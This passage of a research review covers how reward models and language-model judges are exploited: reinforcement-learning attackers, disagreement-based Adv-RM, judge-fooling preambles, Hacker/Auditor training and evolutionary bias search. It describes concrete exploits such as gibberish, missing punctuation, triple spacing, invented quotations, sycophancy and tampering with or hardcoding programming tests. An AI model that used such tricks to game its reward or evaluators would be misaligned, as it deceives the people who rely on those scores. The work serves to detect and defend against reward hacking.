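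But the formula gives only the policy that perfect training would reach, and real training learns from the responses that the policy samples. If a run draws 100,000 responses to this prompt before the policy has changed much, it has less than a 10% chance of sampling the exploit even once, and until it does, no update can make the exploit more likely.

Training can still find a rare exploit if parts of it raise the score on their own. Suppose the exploit combines three features, each of which appears independently in 1% of responses and raises the score by itself. Each feature appears about ten times in a thousand samples, so the policy can learn them separately. Once the first is nearly universal, the full exploit appears once in 10,000 responses, and after the second, once in 100. Best-of-n doesn't benefit from these intermediate steps because it draws every response from the original sampler.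 If the score rises only when all three features occur together, training must first produce the full combination by chance, just as best-of-n must.

Both searches work quickly on features that are already common. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) tested a reward model that overrated responses containing a particular word. About 20% of the sampler's responses contained it. Best-of-16 raised that share to 60%, and PPO raised it to 100%. At a rate of 20%, at least one of 16 samples contains the word 97% of the time, so best-of-16 must often have passed over a response with the word for one without it, because other features also affected the score. In this experiment, the sampler's better responses tended to contain the word, so the selected responses were also better on average, and the search amplified a bias without necessarily finding exploits.

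In later work on attackers trained to find text that reward models overrate, overoptimized policies are only a weak baseline, partly because ordinary training maximizes the proxy reward alone.

### When a KL penalty cannot help

A KL penalty should discourage rare exploits, since the policy has to move far from its starting model to write them often. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether it does depends on how rare the largest errors are. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

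The proxy reward can be modeled as true quality plus an error. The crucial property is the tail of the error's distribution, which describes how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A heavy tail falls more slowly than any decaying exponential, while a light tail is bounded by one.

A policy can raise its average reward by about 10 points by occasionally writing responses whose reward error is above some threshold t. It needs to write them with probability about 10/t. If the starting model writes them with probability q, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is roughly (10/t) · log((10/t)/q).

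Suppose the reward has a heavy tail, and the starting policy writes responses with a reward of about t with probability q = t⁻³. If training raises that probability to 1% for t = 1,000, these responses contribute 0.16 nats to the KL divergence from the starting policy. Raising it to 0.01% for t = 100,000 contributes only 0.0025 nats, although the average reward rises by about 10 in both cases. Rarer and more extreme exploits thus produce the same average gain with less divergence. With a light tail, q = e⁻ᵗ, the contribution is about 10 nats in both cases.

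Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly better than the starting model, because almost all its responses are unchanged. They also show that if the reward is light-tailed, limiting KL divergence limits the average reward. If the error in the reward is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as the KL penalty is weakened.

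They obtain similar results for a search that keeps only responses above a score threshold, which resembles best-of-n with a large n. With sufficiently heavy-tailed errors, the responses that pass a very high threshold are on average no better than the sampler's ordinary output, because a score that high is most likely the result of a single very large error.

The theorem shows that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, but not that training will find them. Capping the reward rules out such policies.

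### Using token search to measure the tail

To test whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, it was unclear whether Starling's scores were heavy-tailed, but those from a smaller reward model based on Pythia were roughly normal.

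Sampling reveals little about the far end of a tail, for the same reason that best-of-1,000 misses a one-in-a-million exploit. So they also ran Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of GCG, to find token sequences with high Starling scores. The best sequence scored 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The best-of-n formula gives the same divergence for choosing the best of about 1.7 million responses, which would raise the reward far more.

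In this test, the strings from gradient search posed little threat to KL-penalized training. The evidence is limited because the search may have missed much higher-scoring sequences, and because the experiments measured the tail of the whole reward rather than the tail of its errors alone. A light-tailed reward suggests that the errors are light-tailed, but doesn't prove it.

The results also appear to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who repeatedly observed overoptimization. It shouldn't occur if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. In one of their constructed examples, quality follows a normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on responses of middling quality. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But very high scores go mostly to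 middling responses with large errors, so selecting for higher scores eventually brings average quality back to the middle. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open models, or that a stronger search would find heavy tails in the open models too.

### The usual finds: length, formatting and confidence

Best-of-n and ordinary training mostly find features that the sampler already writes often, and length is the classic example. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them. When an edit shortened a summary, their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments, optimized policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

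For posts from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't usually ask for advice, adding "What should I do?" to the end of a summary raised its score from the smaller reward model of Stiennon and colleagues about 66% of the time. The larger model made this mistake about 26% of the time.

Recent reward models have similar biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges. They rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They also collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time.

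Only some of these preferences were mistakes. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on about 15% of the list pairs, so people mostly liked the lists too. Their choices differed more than half the time on vague answers and on answers full of jargon. A search that produces more lists may be improving its answers, but one that produces more vagueness or jargon is probably exploiting the reward model's errors.

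Selection can also turn a weak preference in the data into a strong one. In a sample of the reward models' training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two responses had list formatting, annotators chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a reward model that learned exactly this preference would add about 0.64 to a response's score for having a list. Best-of-n would then always choose the response with the list over an otherwise equal one, because it picks the highest score however small the gap.

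Confidence is a more serious problem because it can hide factual errors. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models scored blunt wrong answers higher than hedged ones. When they put hedges in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy at choosing the correct answer over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. If a sampler hedges its less certain answers, best-of-n can discard a cautious correct answer in favour of a confident false one.

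Attempts to remove a bias can also reverse it. Developers of the newer reward models that penalized length in tests by Fein and colleagues had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. When correct solutions to school mathematics problems grew from an average of 171 words to 477, these models more often scored shorter wrong answers above them. A search against these models could drift towards short answers, which a test that looks only for padding would miss.

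## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning, 2022 to 2026

Ordinary policy training can find exploits, as Tiwari and colleagues also found with process reward models, but only as a by-product of seeking high scores. An attacker policy is rewarded for causing the failure itself. Researchers tried this on chatbots before they tried it on reward models. In the chatbot experiments, the attacker tended to find one thing that worked and repeat it, a weakness that recurs in later work.

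### Questions that provoke a chatbot

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one language model write questions intended to draw offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier then estimated the probability that each reply was offensive. The search needed only the chatbot's replies and the classifier's scores, not the weights of either. They compared four ways of producing the questions:

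- In zero-shot sampling, they gave the model the start of a list of questions to ask someone and sampled 500,000 continuations.
- In few-shot sampling, they put five of those questions in the prompt as examples, favouring ones that had worked. If the classifier gave one question's reply a probability of 0.9 and another's 0.1, the first was about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn.
- In supervised training, they fine-tuned the model on the zero-shot questions that had worked.
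- In reinforcement learning, they started from the fine-tuned model and rewarded it with −log(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability. This reward is 2.3 for p = 0.9 and 4.6 for p = 0.99. A KL penalty kept the model from collapsing onto a single question.

The zero-shot questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, or 18,444 times in total. Few-shot sampling raised the rate while keeping the questions about as varied. Supervised training reached a similar rate with less variety. Reinforcement learning with the weakest KL penalty drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as "If you were invisible, what would you do?" With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as effective and as varied as those written by paid human adversaries.

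The same classifier supplied the reward and measured success, so some of the 40% may be replies it wrongly labeled offensive. Perez and colleagues advise having people or other classifiers confirm the failures if the classifier is unreliable. The problem is more serious when the attack targets a scorer.

*No Offense Taken* (2023), a smaller experiment with GPT-2 Large as the attacker, shows how much reinforcement learning depends on its starting point. Training raised the rate of offensive replies only from 3.71% to 4.15% when the attacker had first been fine-tuned on zero-shot questions. An attacker that rarely samples a successful question has little to learn from. With an attacker fine-tuned on few-shot questions, the rate rose from 42.05% to 68.91%. The questions also became more alike, with Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, rising from 50.96 to 59.48. Later work, such as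 *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), aimed for attacks that were both varied and successful.

### Rewarding text on which two models disagree

An attacker on a reward model writes responses instead of questions. It can't consult people about every response it samples, so Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, uses a second reward model as a stand-in for the gold judgement during training. Write s₁ for the target's score and s₂ for the second model's score, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker receives

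- s₁ − λ·s₂ if s₁ > T(x)
- s₁ − C otherwise.

The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for the starting model's responses to prompt x. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ.

Suppose λ = 10 and the threshold is 0. A response that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model gets a reward of 1 + 20 = 21. A response that scores 1 with both models gets 1 − 10 = −9. A one-point fall in the second model's score raises the reward ten times as much as a one-point rise in the target's. The attacker therefore looks for the text that the second model scores lowest among those the target still rates above average.

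The constant C should make any response that misses the threshold earn less than any response that passes it. The appendix sets C = −25, but the formula subtracts C, so this adds 25 points. A response that the target scores −0.5 would then earn 24.5, more than the successful exploit above. The formula was presumably meant to subtract 25, which would give −25.5. Even then, a passing response could earn less than a failing one, since a response with scores of 1 and 3 passes the threshold and earns −29. However, the attacker has no reason to write either response.

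The large λ matters because two models can give a response different scores even when both rate it highly. With equal weights, a response with scores of 4 and 2 gets the same reward, 2, as one with scores of 1 and −1, although only the second response has a low score from either model. With λ = 10, the rewards are −16 and 11. When Bukharin and colleagues used equal weights, the attack success rate under their strict rule fell from 92.91% to 16.41%.

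Removing the threshold reduced the success rate to 0%. Without it, a response with scores of −3 and −5 gets a reward of 47, so the attacker can get a high reward by writing text that both models score very low.

Training uses REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. If four responses earn 21, −9, −9 and −25.5, the last three average −14.5, so the update treats the first as 35.5 points better than expected and makes it more likely. After training, a filter keeps only responses that pass the threshold and whose s₁ − λ·s₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the starting model's average. Without this filter, the success rate was 73.27%.

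### Results against a simulated gold model

In the synthetic experiments, Bukharin and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge to relabel an open preference dataset. They trained the target and the second model on these labels, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter language model and changing only the random order of the data. The attacker wrote four responses to each of 128 test prompts, and the researchers kept the response with the largest weighted disagreement for each prompt.

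All 128 attacks succeeded under both the loose and the strict rule. A policy trained on the proxy reward for three times the best number of steps succeeded on 7.59% of prompts under the loose rule and 1.34% under the strict one. It often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Having a language model rewrite responses in styles such as Shakespearean English or biblical prose never succeeded.

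This is strong evidence that the attacker finds real errors in this setting, and that even near-identical reward models make different errors on unusual text. But the gold model labelled all the training data, so the data contained no systematic mistakes for both models to learn. Human preference data does contain such mistakes, and the synthetic experiment can't show whether the attack would find the errors that reward models learn from them.

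### Three real reward models, and judges that disagree

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard benchmark. One of the three, Llama-Nemotron 70B, was the second model in attacks on the other two, and an unpublished in-house model filled that role in attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B. Four annotators judged about 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced each response. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged attacks on 128 prompts, and their verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two responses was reversed.

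| Target | Exploit found | Success judged by people | By DeepSeek-R1 | By Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83.01% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | No punctuation | 78.85% | 76% | 82% |

People counted only 18% to 24% of the overoptimized policies' attempts as successes, so the trained attacker was far better on all three targets.

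For Llama-Nemotron 70B, however, the estimated success rate depends heavily on the judge. The standard error of the human figure is about 5 points, so the gap between 83% and 24% is too large to be due to chance. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial text may fool language-model judges too. A person reading a long answer will probably notice a patch of gibberish, but a language model may overlook it, as the reward model did. Requiring the same verdict in both orders may also lower Llama 405B's figures, because a success isn't counted if the judge's verdict changes with the order.

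The two language models also differed sharply on a simpler attack, TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms. TextFooler's success rate against Skywork-Gemma 27B was 56% when judged by DeepSeek-R1, 2% when judged by Llama 405B, and about 20% when judged by people. A developer who relied on either model alone would have badly misjudged the attack's success rate.

Each target had a different weakness. Exploits transferred weakly in some cases involving the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models. The attacker's objective partly explains this. When attacking Nemotron 340B, the attacker received more reward for text that Llama-Nemotron 70B scored low, so training selected against exploits that worked on both. The lack of transfer from Nemotron 340B to Llama-Nemotron 70B is therefore only weak evidence that the models have different faults. When the attacker targeted Llama-Nemotron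 70B, the second model was the in-house one, so the lack of transfer to Nemotron 340B is better evidence that the weaknesses were specific to each model.

The gibberish exploit also shows that an attacker trained from a fluent language model won't necessarily write fluent text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) later focused on such text.

### Retraining on the attacks

A successful attack can be used as a training example without human annotation. Bukharin and colleagues pair the attacker's response, labelled as rejected, with a response from the starting model, labelled as chosen. They take the chosen response from those that the target reward model scores above average, to avoid teaching the new reward model to prefer poor answers. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and then train a new attacker against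 it. After two rounds, the same attack procedure no longer worked.

Relying on the second model's labels is risky because nobody reads the pairs. If people confirm only about 80% of attacks, as they did for two of the real targets, roughly a fifth of the automatic labels could be wrong or describe a tie. The retraining experiments used smaller reward models with 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether retraining would fix the larger targets or how many of those targets' labels would be wrong.

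Policies trained on the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary ones. Their best quality was only slightly higher in the synthetic setting, so the main benefit was longer training without harm. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, at 83.99% against 83.29%. A method that takes less compute, adding pairs that contain random responses to other prompts, was also a strong baseline, but policy training was less stable with it.

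Performance peaked at about 1,000 attack examples and declined as more were added. Bukharin and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of variety in the attacks. A thousand unpunctuated answers, for example, may teach a reward model to penalize missing punctuation and little else. Perez and colleagues had the same lack of variety in their "invisible" questions.

Adv-RM also triples the compute required. Training an ordinary reward model takes 32 GPU-hours and training a policy on it takes 192, for a total of 224. Each round of Adv-RM trains another attacker and another reward model, so two rounds add 448 GPU-hours and bring the total to 672.

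### Does the second model see what the first misses?

If Adv-RM's two models both overrate a response, the attacker gets a negative reward, like the −9 in the example above. Training therefore steers the attacker away from faults that the two models share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss responses that fool every reward model in use.

For the three real targets, human judgements usually agreed with the second model when it disagreed strongly with the target. Smaller disagreements are much less informative. In the synthetic setting, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05 for the starting model's responses and −0.70 for the attacker's. Part of that difference is expected, because the attacker's responses cover a much wider range of disagreement, which tends to strengthen a correlation.

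*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models independently from one small language model and found that they disagreed on identical prompt-response pairs. The disagreement reflected real differences in the preferences they had learned, not just noise from training. The result doesn't show that the models are correct when they agree.

In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) measured both possibilities. They trained five preference models, each on a separate set of prompts. A preference model takes two responses together and returns the probability that people prefer the first. For each new comparison, they calculated the variance of the five probabilities and checked the average against a language model's judgement, which served as the gold standard.

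Disagreement between the models was a real but modest sign of error. Accuracy was 92.0% in the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement and 59.4% in the tenth with the most. A randomly chosen error had more disagreement than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The overall error rate was 24.3%, so the tenth with the most disagreement contained only about 17% of the errors.

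They then trained two policies, a Leader and a Follower, to play a game. The Leader writes a response meant to limit how much the preference models can disagree. The Follower reads that response and writes an alternative meant to maximize their disagreement. Both policies have KL penalties. The optimal Follower has the same form as the optimal policy in ordinary KL-penalized training, but with disagreement in place of the reward.

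On new prompts, training raised average disagreement from 0.0051 to 0.0139. Formenti and colleagues set a threshold that 10% of the untrained pair's comparisons exceeded, and 33.7% of the trained pair's comparisons exceeded it. Comparisons that exceeded the threshold and reversed the gold preference made up 9.6% of the trained pair's output and 4.4% of the untrained pair's. When the researchers required the gold judge to favour one response with a probability above 0.8, these shares fell to 7.0% and 2.6%.

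But the trained pair produced fewer errors in total. The preference models were wrong on 19.4% of its comparisons and 34.3% of the untrained pair's. Subtracting the errors above the threshold leaves 9.8% for the trained pair and 29.9% for the untrained pair. So about 87% of the errors on the untrained pair's ordinary text fell below the threshold, where a search for disagreement wouldn't flag them. Some of these may be near ties, because the two untrained policies started as the same model and probably wrote similar responses. Even so, the experiment gives good reason to doubt that a search for disagreement finds most of a reward model's errors.

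### An attacker with no second model

In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker against a language-model judge, Command R+, using only the judge's scores. The judge writes a short critique of an answer and rates it from 1 to 10. The attacker writes a preamble, a set of instructions that goes in front of the question, and a separate model with fixed weights then answers. The judge receives only the question and the answer.

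For each question, the attacker writes two preambles, which lead to answers with ratings R and R′. Write r for the ratio of the first preamble's current probability to its probability under the attacker's starting model, and r′ for the same ratio for the second. The loss is

(R − R′ − β(log r − log r′))².

If the answers receive scores of 9 and 7, the loss reaches zero when training has multiplied the odds of the better preamble over the worse one by e^(2/β). KL-penalized reinforcement learning has the same optimum. Alazraki and colleagues chose β = 0.03, which makes this factor about e⁶⁷, so the penalty hardly restrained the attacker.

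The preambles raised the average rating of a small model, Command R7B, from 7.29 to 7.93. Command R's rating rose from 7.83 to 8.18, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 8.06 to 8.22. The gain for Llama was only slightly larger than that from a fixed phrase that earlier researchers had found by searching a vocabulary one word at a time.

The preambles barely changed human ratings. Expert annotators, who didn't know which answers came from the attack, gave Command R7B's answers an average of 6.22 without the preambles and 6.24 with them. On mathematics and reasoning questions, where the judge's ratings rose most, the three models' average accuracy was 45.9% without the preambles and 44.2% with them. Alazraki and colleagues think layout may explain the judge's higher ratings, because the answers with preambles presented the reasoning in separate paragraphs with clear headings.

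The attack is also hard to notice. Annotators who knew about the possible attacks flagged 14% of the answers written with preambles, compared with 12% of ordinary answers and 97% of answers that ended with the fixed phrase. A filter for improbable word sequences missed 90% of the answers written with preambles.

These answers are overrated, but most aren't exploits, since a good answer with a more attractive layout is still good. The attacker found a way to add about half a point to almost any answer without improving it, which would matter a lot to anyone using the judge to rank models.

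Unlike the exploits from Adv-RM, the preambles transferred to three judges that weren't used in training. They raised Command R7B's average rating from 7.58 to 8.07 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, from 6.40 to 6.71 with GPT-4o-mini, and from 9.02 to 9.44 with Claude Haiku. A plausible explanation is that Adv-RM penalizes its attacker when a second model also rates the text highly, while the preamble writer can exploit a preference that many judges share. The two studies also attacked different kinds of scorer, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

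The preambles varied much more than the answers. One, shown in conference slides by Alazraki, Tan and colleagues for *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, tells the model to read the question carefully and attend to every detail. Llama's preambles were often repetitive, and without an instruction to start from they became meaningless strings of characters. The resulting answers still received higher ratings. A search can therefore produce preambles that are not natural language while the answers the judge sees remain fluent.

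### Replacing the second model with a check or a detector

In mathematics, the attacker can learn from a check against a reference solution. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained a generator to corrupt correct solution steps. The generator earns 1 for a wrong step that the process reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the model rejects, and −1 for a step that is still correct. The penalty keeps the generator from earning reward by writing correct steps, which an attacker that maximizes the proxy reward can do.

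The process reward model trains at the same time, half on correct steps and half on errors from current and earlier versions of the generator. When other language models used it to choose between candidate steps, their accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher than with the best competing process reward model. The result depends on an automatic check that compares a step's wording, numbers and order of operations with the reference solution. This check avoids the biases of a second reward model, but it may count a valid step as wrong because the step takes an unfamiliar approach. Juneja and colleagues' method also requires a written solution for every problem.

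Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a detector for use on ordinary requests. Their attacker, the Hacker, competes with a small network, the Auditor, that reads the reward model's internal state and estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward is

proxy reward + 0.5 · log A,

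with a KL penalty to keep its text plausible. A response with a proxy reward of 2 earns 1.95 if A = 0.9, but −0.30 if A = 0.01. The Hacker therefore needs text that scores well and also gets past the Auditor.

This reward does not require the text to be bad, and a truly excellent response would earn the maximum. In practice, 71% of the Hacker's outputs were verified exploits. When Beigi and colleagues instead multiplied the proxy reward by a power of A, the share fell to 44%, because that objective drew the Hacker towards ordinary good answers.

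The Auditor learns from examples of exploits, but labelling every high-scoring response as an exploit would include good ones. Beigi and colleagues therefore compare the Hacker's response with a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt. If the Hacker's response has a higher proxy reward than the chosen one, let G be the difference divided by the gap in proxy reward between the chosen and rejected responses. Otherwise, let G be 0. Let C be the cosine of the angle, in the reward model's internal state, between the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one and the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's. They use the Hacker's response as an example of an exploit if (1 − C)·G is high.

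Suppose the rejected, chosen and Hacker responses score 1, 3 and 5, so G = 1. If C = 0.9, the response has moved in much the same direction as the human preference, and (1 − C)·G is 0.1. If C = 0.2, it rises to 0.8 and the response looks suspicious. The method needs white-box access, although the Hacker learns only from scores.

In a test on 500 good responses and 500 exploits with similarly high proxy rewards, the Auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 for the good responses and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, given only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. The reward model's internal state therefore contained information about these exploits that its final score left out.

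Beigi and colleagues use the Auditor during ordinary policy training by multiplying the proxy reward by A², or by A³ for programming tasks. With A², a response with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, and one with A = 0.21 keeps about 4%. This works only if scores are positive, since multiplying −2 by 0.04 would raise the score of a suspicious response. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so a developer would have to rescale them first.

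Beigi and colleagues compared Adv-RM with the Hacker and the Auditor on sycophancy, the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees. A policy based on Llama 3.1 8B had a sycophancy rate of 34.1% before reinforcement learning and 67.6% after ordinary training. The rate was 47.6% with a reward model retrained by Adv-RM, 43.1% with one retrained on the Hacker's responses, and 36.4% with the Auditor. They conclude that disagreement between two reward models is ineffective against such exploits because both models learned the same biases from their data.

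That conclusion goes further than their results. Adv-RM removed 20 of the 33.5 percentage points that ordinary training had added. But simply averaging several reward models brought the rate down to 49.8%, so the trained attacker contributed little beyond what an ensemble provides. The Hacker's data did better, which fits the explanation of shared biases, but the two attackers also differ in other ways, including the KL penalty.

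The Hacker's exploits also generalized more widely than Adv-RM's. Training a Hacker only on programming tasks, where it could cheat by tampering with tests or hardcoding their expected outputs, raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training one on sycophancy raised its rate of cheating on programming tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%. The Auditor's ability to detect exploits transferred less evenly. Training it on sycophancy helped it detect padded answers and vice versa, but its accuracy was often only slightly better than chance when transferring to or from programming.

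Beigi and colleagues note that their method can miss failures that align with human preferences or come from faults in the preference data. If annotators had regularly chosen flattering answers, a more flattering answer would have C close to 1 no matter how high its score, so the filter would not pass it to the Auditor as an exploit.

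## Evolutionary search with language models, 2024 to 2026

Evolutionary search keeps a list of candidates, which a person can read at any stage to see what the search has found. An attacker policy instead stores what it has learned in its weights, and it often learns only one way to exploit the reward model.

### Varying text without breaking it

Evolutionary search takes three operations from biology. Selection keeps the candidates with the best scores. Mutation makes altered copies of a survivor, and recombination builds a new candidate from parts of two survivors. The search then scores the new candidates and repeats the cycle.

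Random mutation works badly on text. Replacing a random word in "contains extra spacing between words" might give "contains extra lemon between words", which is meaningless. Joining the first half of one answer to the second half of another usually fails too. Such a search uses most of its evaluations on broken candidates, and it has no gradients to indicate in advance which changes are promising.

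A language model is a better mutator because its variations usually still make sense. Asked to vary the same phrase, it might write "puts three spaces between words", a slightly different idea that the search can test. It can also combine two ideas into one sentence, or use the scores of earlier candidates to write new ones. But it proposes what language models tend to write, so the search may never try some candidates.

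When the candidates are particular responses or phrases, the search only has to score each one. In 2024, for example, Raina and colleagues used a greedy search to build short phrases that made language-model judges give higher ratings.

A bias hypothesis takes more work to test, because a response with the named feature may score well for some other reason. The search therefore has to compare many responses with and without the feature. But a confirmed hypothesis gives developers a written description of what the reward model gets wrong, and it also applies to prompts that weren't used in the search.

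### Measuring a bias hypothesis

Wang and colleagues search for hypotheses of this kind. They take a sampled response and have a language model, the rewriter, add one feature while changing as little else as possible. The rewriter must even leave mistakes alone. For a feature A, they then calculate two numbers:

- score change = average of s(x, y with A) − s(x, y without A)
- judge win rate = share of pairs in which the judge prefers y with A, counting a tie as half.

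The judge, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, provides the gold judgement. A feature counts as a bias if its score change is above 0 and its win rate is below 0.5.

Each search covers one topic, such as requests for a how-to guide, because a reward model's preferences can depend on the topic. In a preliminary test, adding a list raised the score by an average of 2.30 on how-to requests but only 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts. Wang and colleagues wrote descriptions of 20 topics and had language models generate the prompts, which may differ from what real users ask.

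### Proposing and selecting hypotheses

To get the first hypotheses, Wang and colleagues sample responses from six open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and score the responses with the target reward model. Another language model reads several responses to the same prompt and their scores, then proposes features that might explain the differences in score.

The proposer receives reversed scores, so the response that the target scores highest appears to have the lowest score. The proposer therefore searches for features of responses that appear bad, which directs it towards faults. The instructions also don't mention reward-model biases, since mentioning them might lead the proposer to list the well-known ones.

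After merging similar proposals, the search starts with 64 hypotheses. It tests them on 16 prompts in the first round and 32 in each later round. It first drops up to 40% of them, choosing those with the lowest score changes. It then runs the judge on the rest and drops up to 30%, choosing those with the highest win rates. The judge accounts for most of the cost, so running it second saves money.

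The search keeps the 16 remaining hypotheses closest to the Pareto frontier. A hypothesis is on the frontier if no other has both a higher score change and a lower win rate. A language model then writes four variations of each survivor, and the survivors and variations go into the next round. The search has no separate recombination step, but the model also receives the other survivors and the history of the hypothesis it is varying.

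Here is one generation with invented hypotheses and numbers, in a population with room for two survivors:

| Invented hypothesis | Score change | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a study without naming it | +1.2 | 0.30 |
| Repeats the question before answering | +0.4 | 0.20 |
| Ends by offering more help | +0.9 | 0.55 |
| Answers sarcastically | −1.5 | 0.10 |

The search drops sarcasm because the reward model gives it a low score, and the offer of help because the judge rates it highly. It keeps the other two. The unnamed study has the higher score change and the repeated question has the lower win rate, so neither is better on both measures.

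Suppose a variation of the first, "gives a precise percentage without a source", has a score change of +1.9 and a win rate of 0.22. It replaces its parent because it does better on both measures. The repeated question survives because its win rate of 0.20 is still the lowest.

### Does the evolution help?

Keeping hypotheses that only the judge strongly dislikes may seem wasteful, but it led to the most surprising find. One sampled response happened to contain a typo, so the proposer suggested spelling errors. The search then produced this line of descent:

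| Round | Hypothesis | Score change | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The first two lowered the score, so they were not biases. A search that ranked hypotheses by score change alone would probably have discarded both and never reached the spacing.

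To test whether the rounds helped in general, Wang and colleagues compared three searches with the same budget of 320 hypotheses. One ran five rounds with four variations per survivor, and another ran three rounds with eight. The third was a flat best-of-N search that started with 64 hypotheses, had a language model write four variations of each without seeing any results, and tested all 320 once.

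The searches also had similar testing budgets. Before duplicates were removed, the five-round search paired hypotheses with prompts 11,264 times, compared with 10,240 for each of the others, so retesting its survivors gave it only a small advantage in budget.

The researchers compared the results partly by a measure that rewards variety. Each confirmed bias adds its score change, multiplied by 1 minus its highest similarity to any stronger bias on the list, so finding the same bias again in different words adds little to the total. For example, two biases with score changes of 2.0 and 1.5 and a similarity of 0.8 would add up to 2.0 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 2.3.

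The five-round search did best, followed by the three-round search and then the flat one. The order was roughly consistent across the six topics that yielded any confirmed biases. This favours evolution, but the size of its advantage is unclear because Wang and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each search. They say that firm conclusions would require more runs.

### What the search found in Skywork-V2-8B

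The target was Skywork-V2-8B, one of Liu and colleagues' reward models, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. After the final round, Wang and colleagues retested the remaining hypotheses on new prompts, using GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast as rewriters. They then removed duplicates and features that people wouldn't consider undesirable. This left 17 hypotheses from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of them passed a final test on unseen prompts.

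That test required statistically significant results for both the reward model and the judge, each with at least two of the three rewriters. It excluded some harmless preferences. For example, ending answers to programming questions with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9, but the judge's win rate was 0.50, so the phrase didn't make the answers worse.

The clearest error was the score increase from triple spacing. On questions about political events and figures, triple spacing raised the average score by 1.00 to 1.27, depending on the rewriter, but the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 2% of the time. None of the sampled responses contained triple spaces, so best-of-n sampling from those models would almost certainly have missed this error.

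The preference also depended heavily on the topic. Triple spacing raised the score by 2.37 when users asked for support for a conspiracy theory, but lowered it by 3.68 when they wanted a workplace email. The average over all 20 topics, weighted equally, was only about 0.07, so a search that pooled the topics would probably have missed this preference.

The discovery with the most serious consequences was that invented evidence raised scores. On questions about made-up events, adding an uncited quotation from a named official raised the score by 1.10 to 1.29, but the judge preferred the edited response at most 18% of the time. In one example, the original response said that it couldn't provide information about a newspaper's corrections, and the rewriter added a denial from a fictitious editor-in-chief, Jane Doe.

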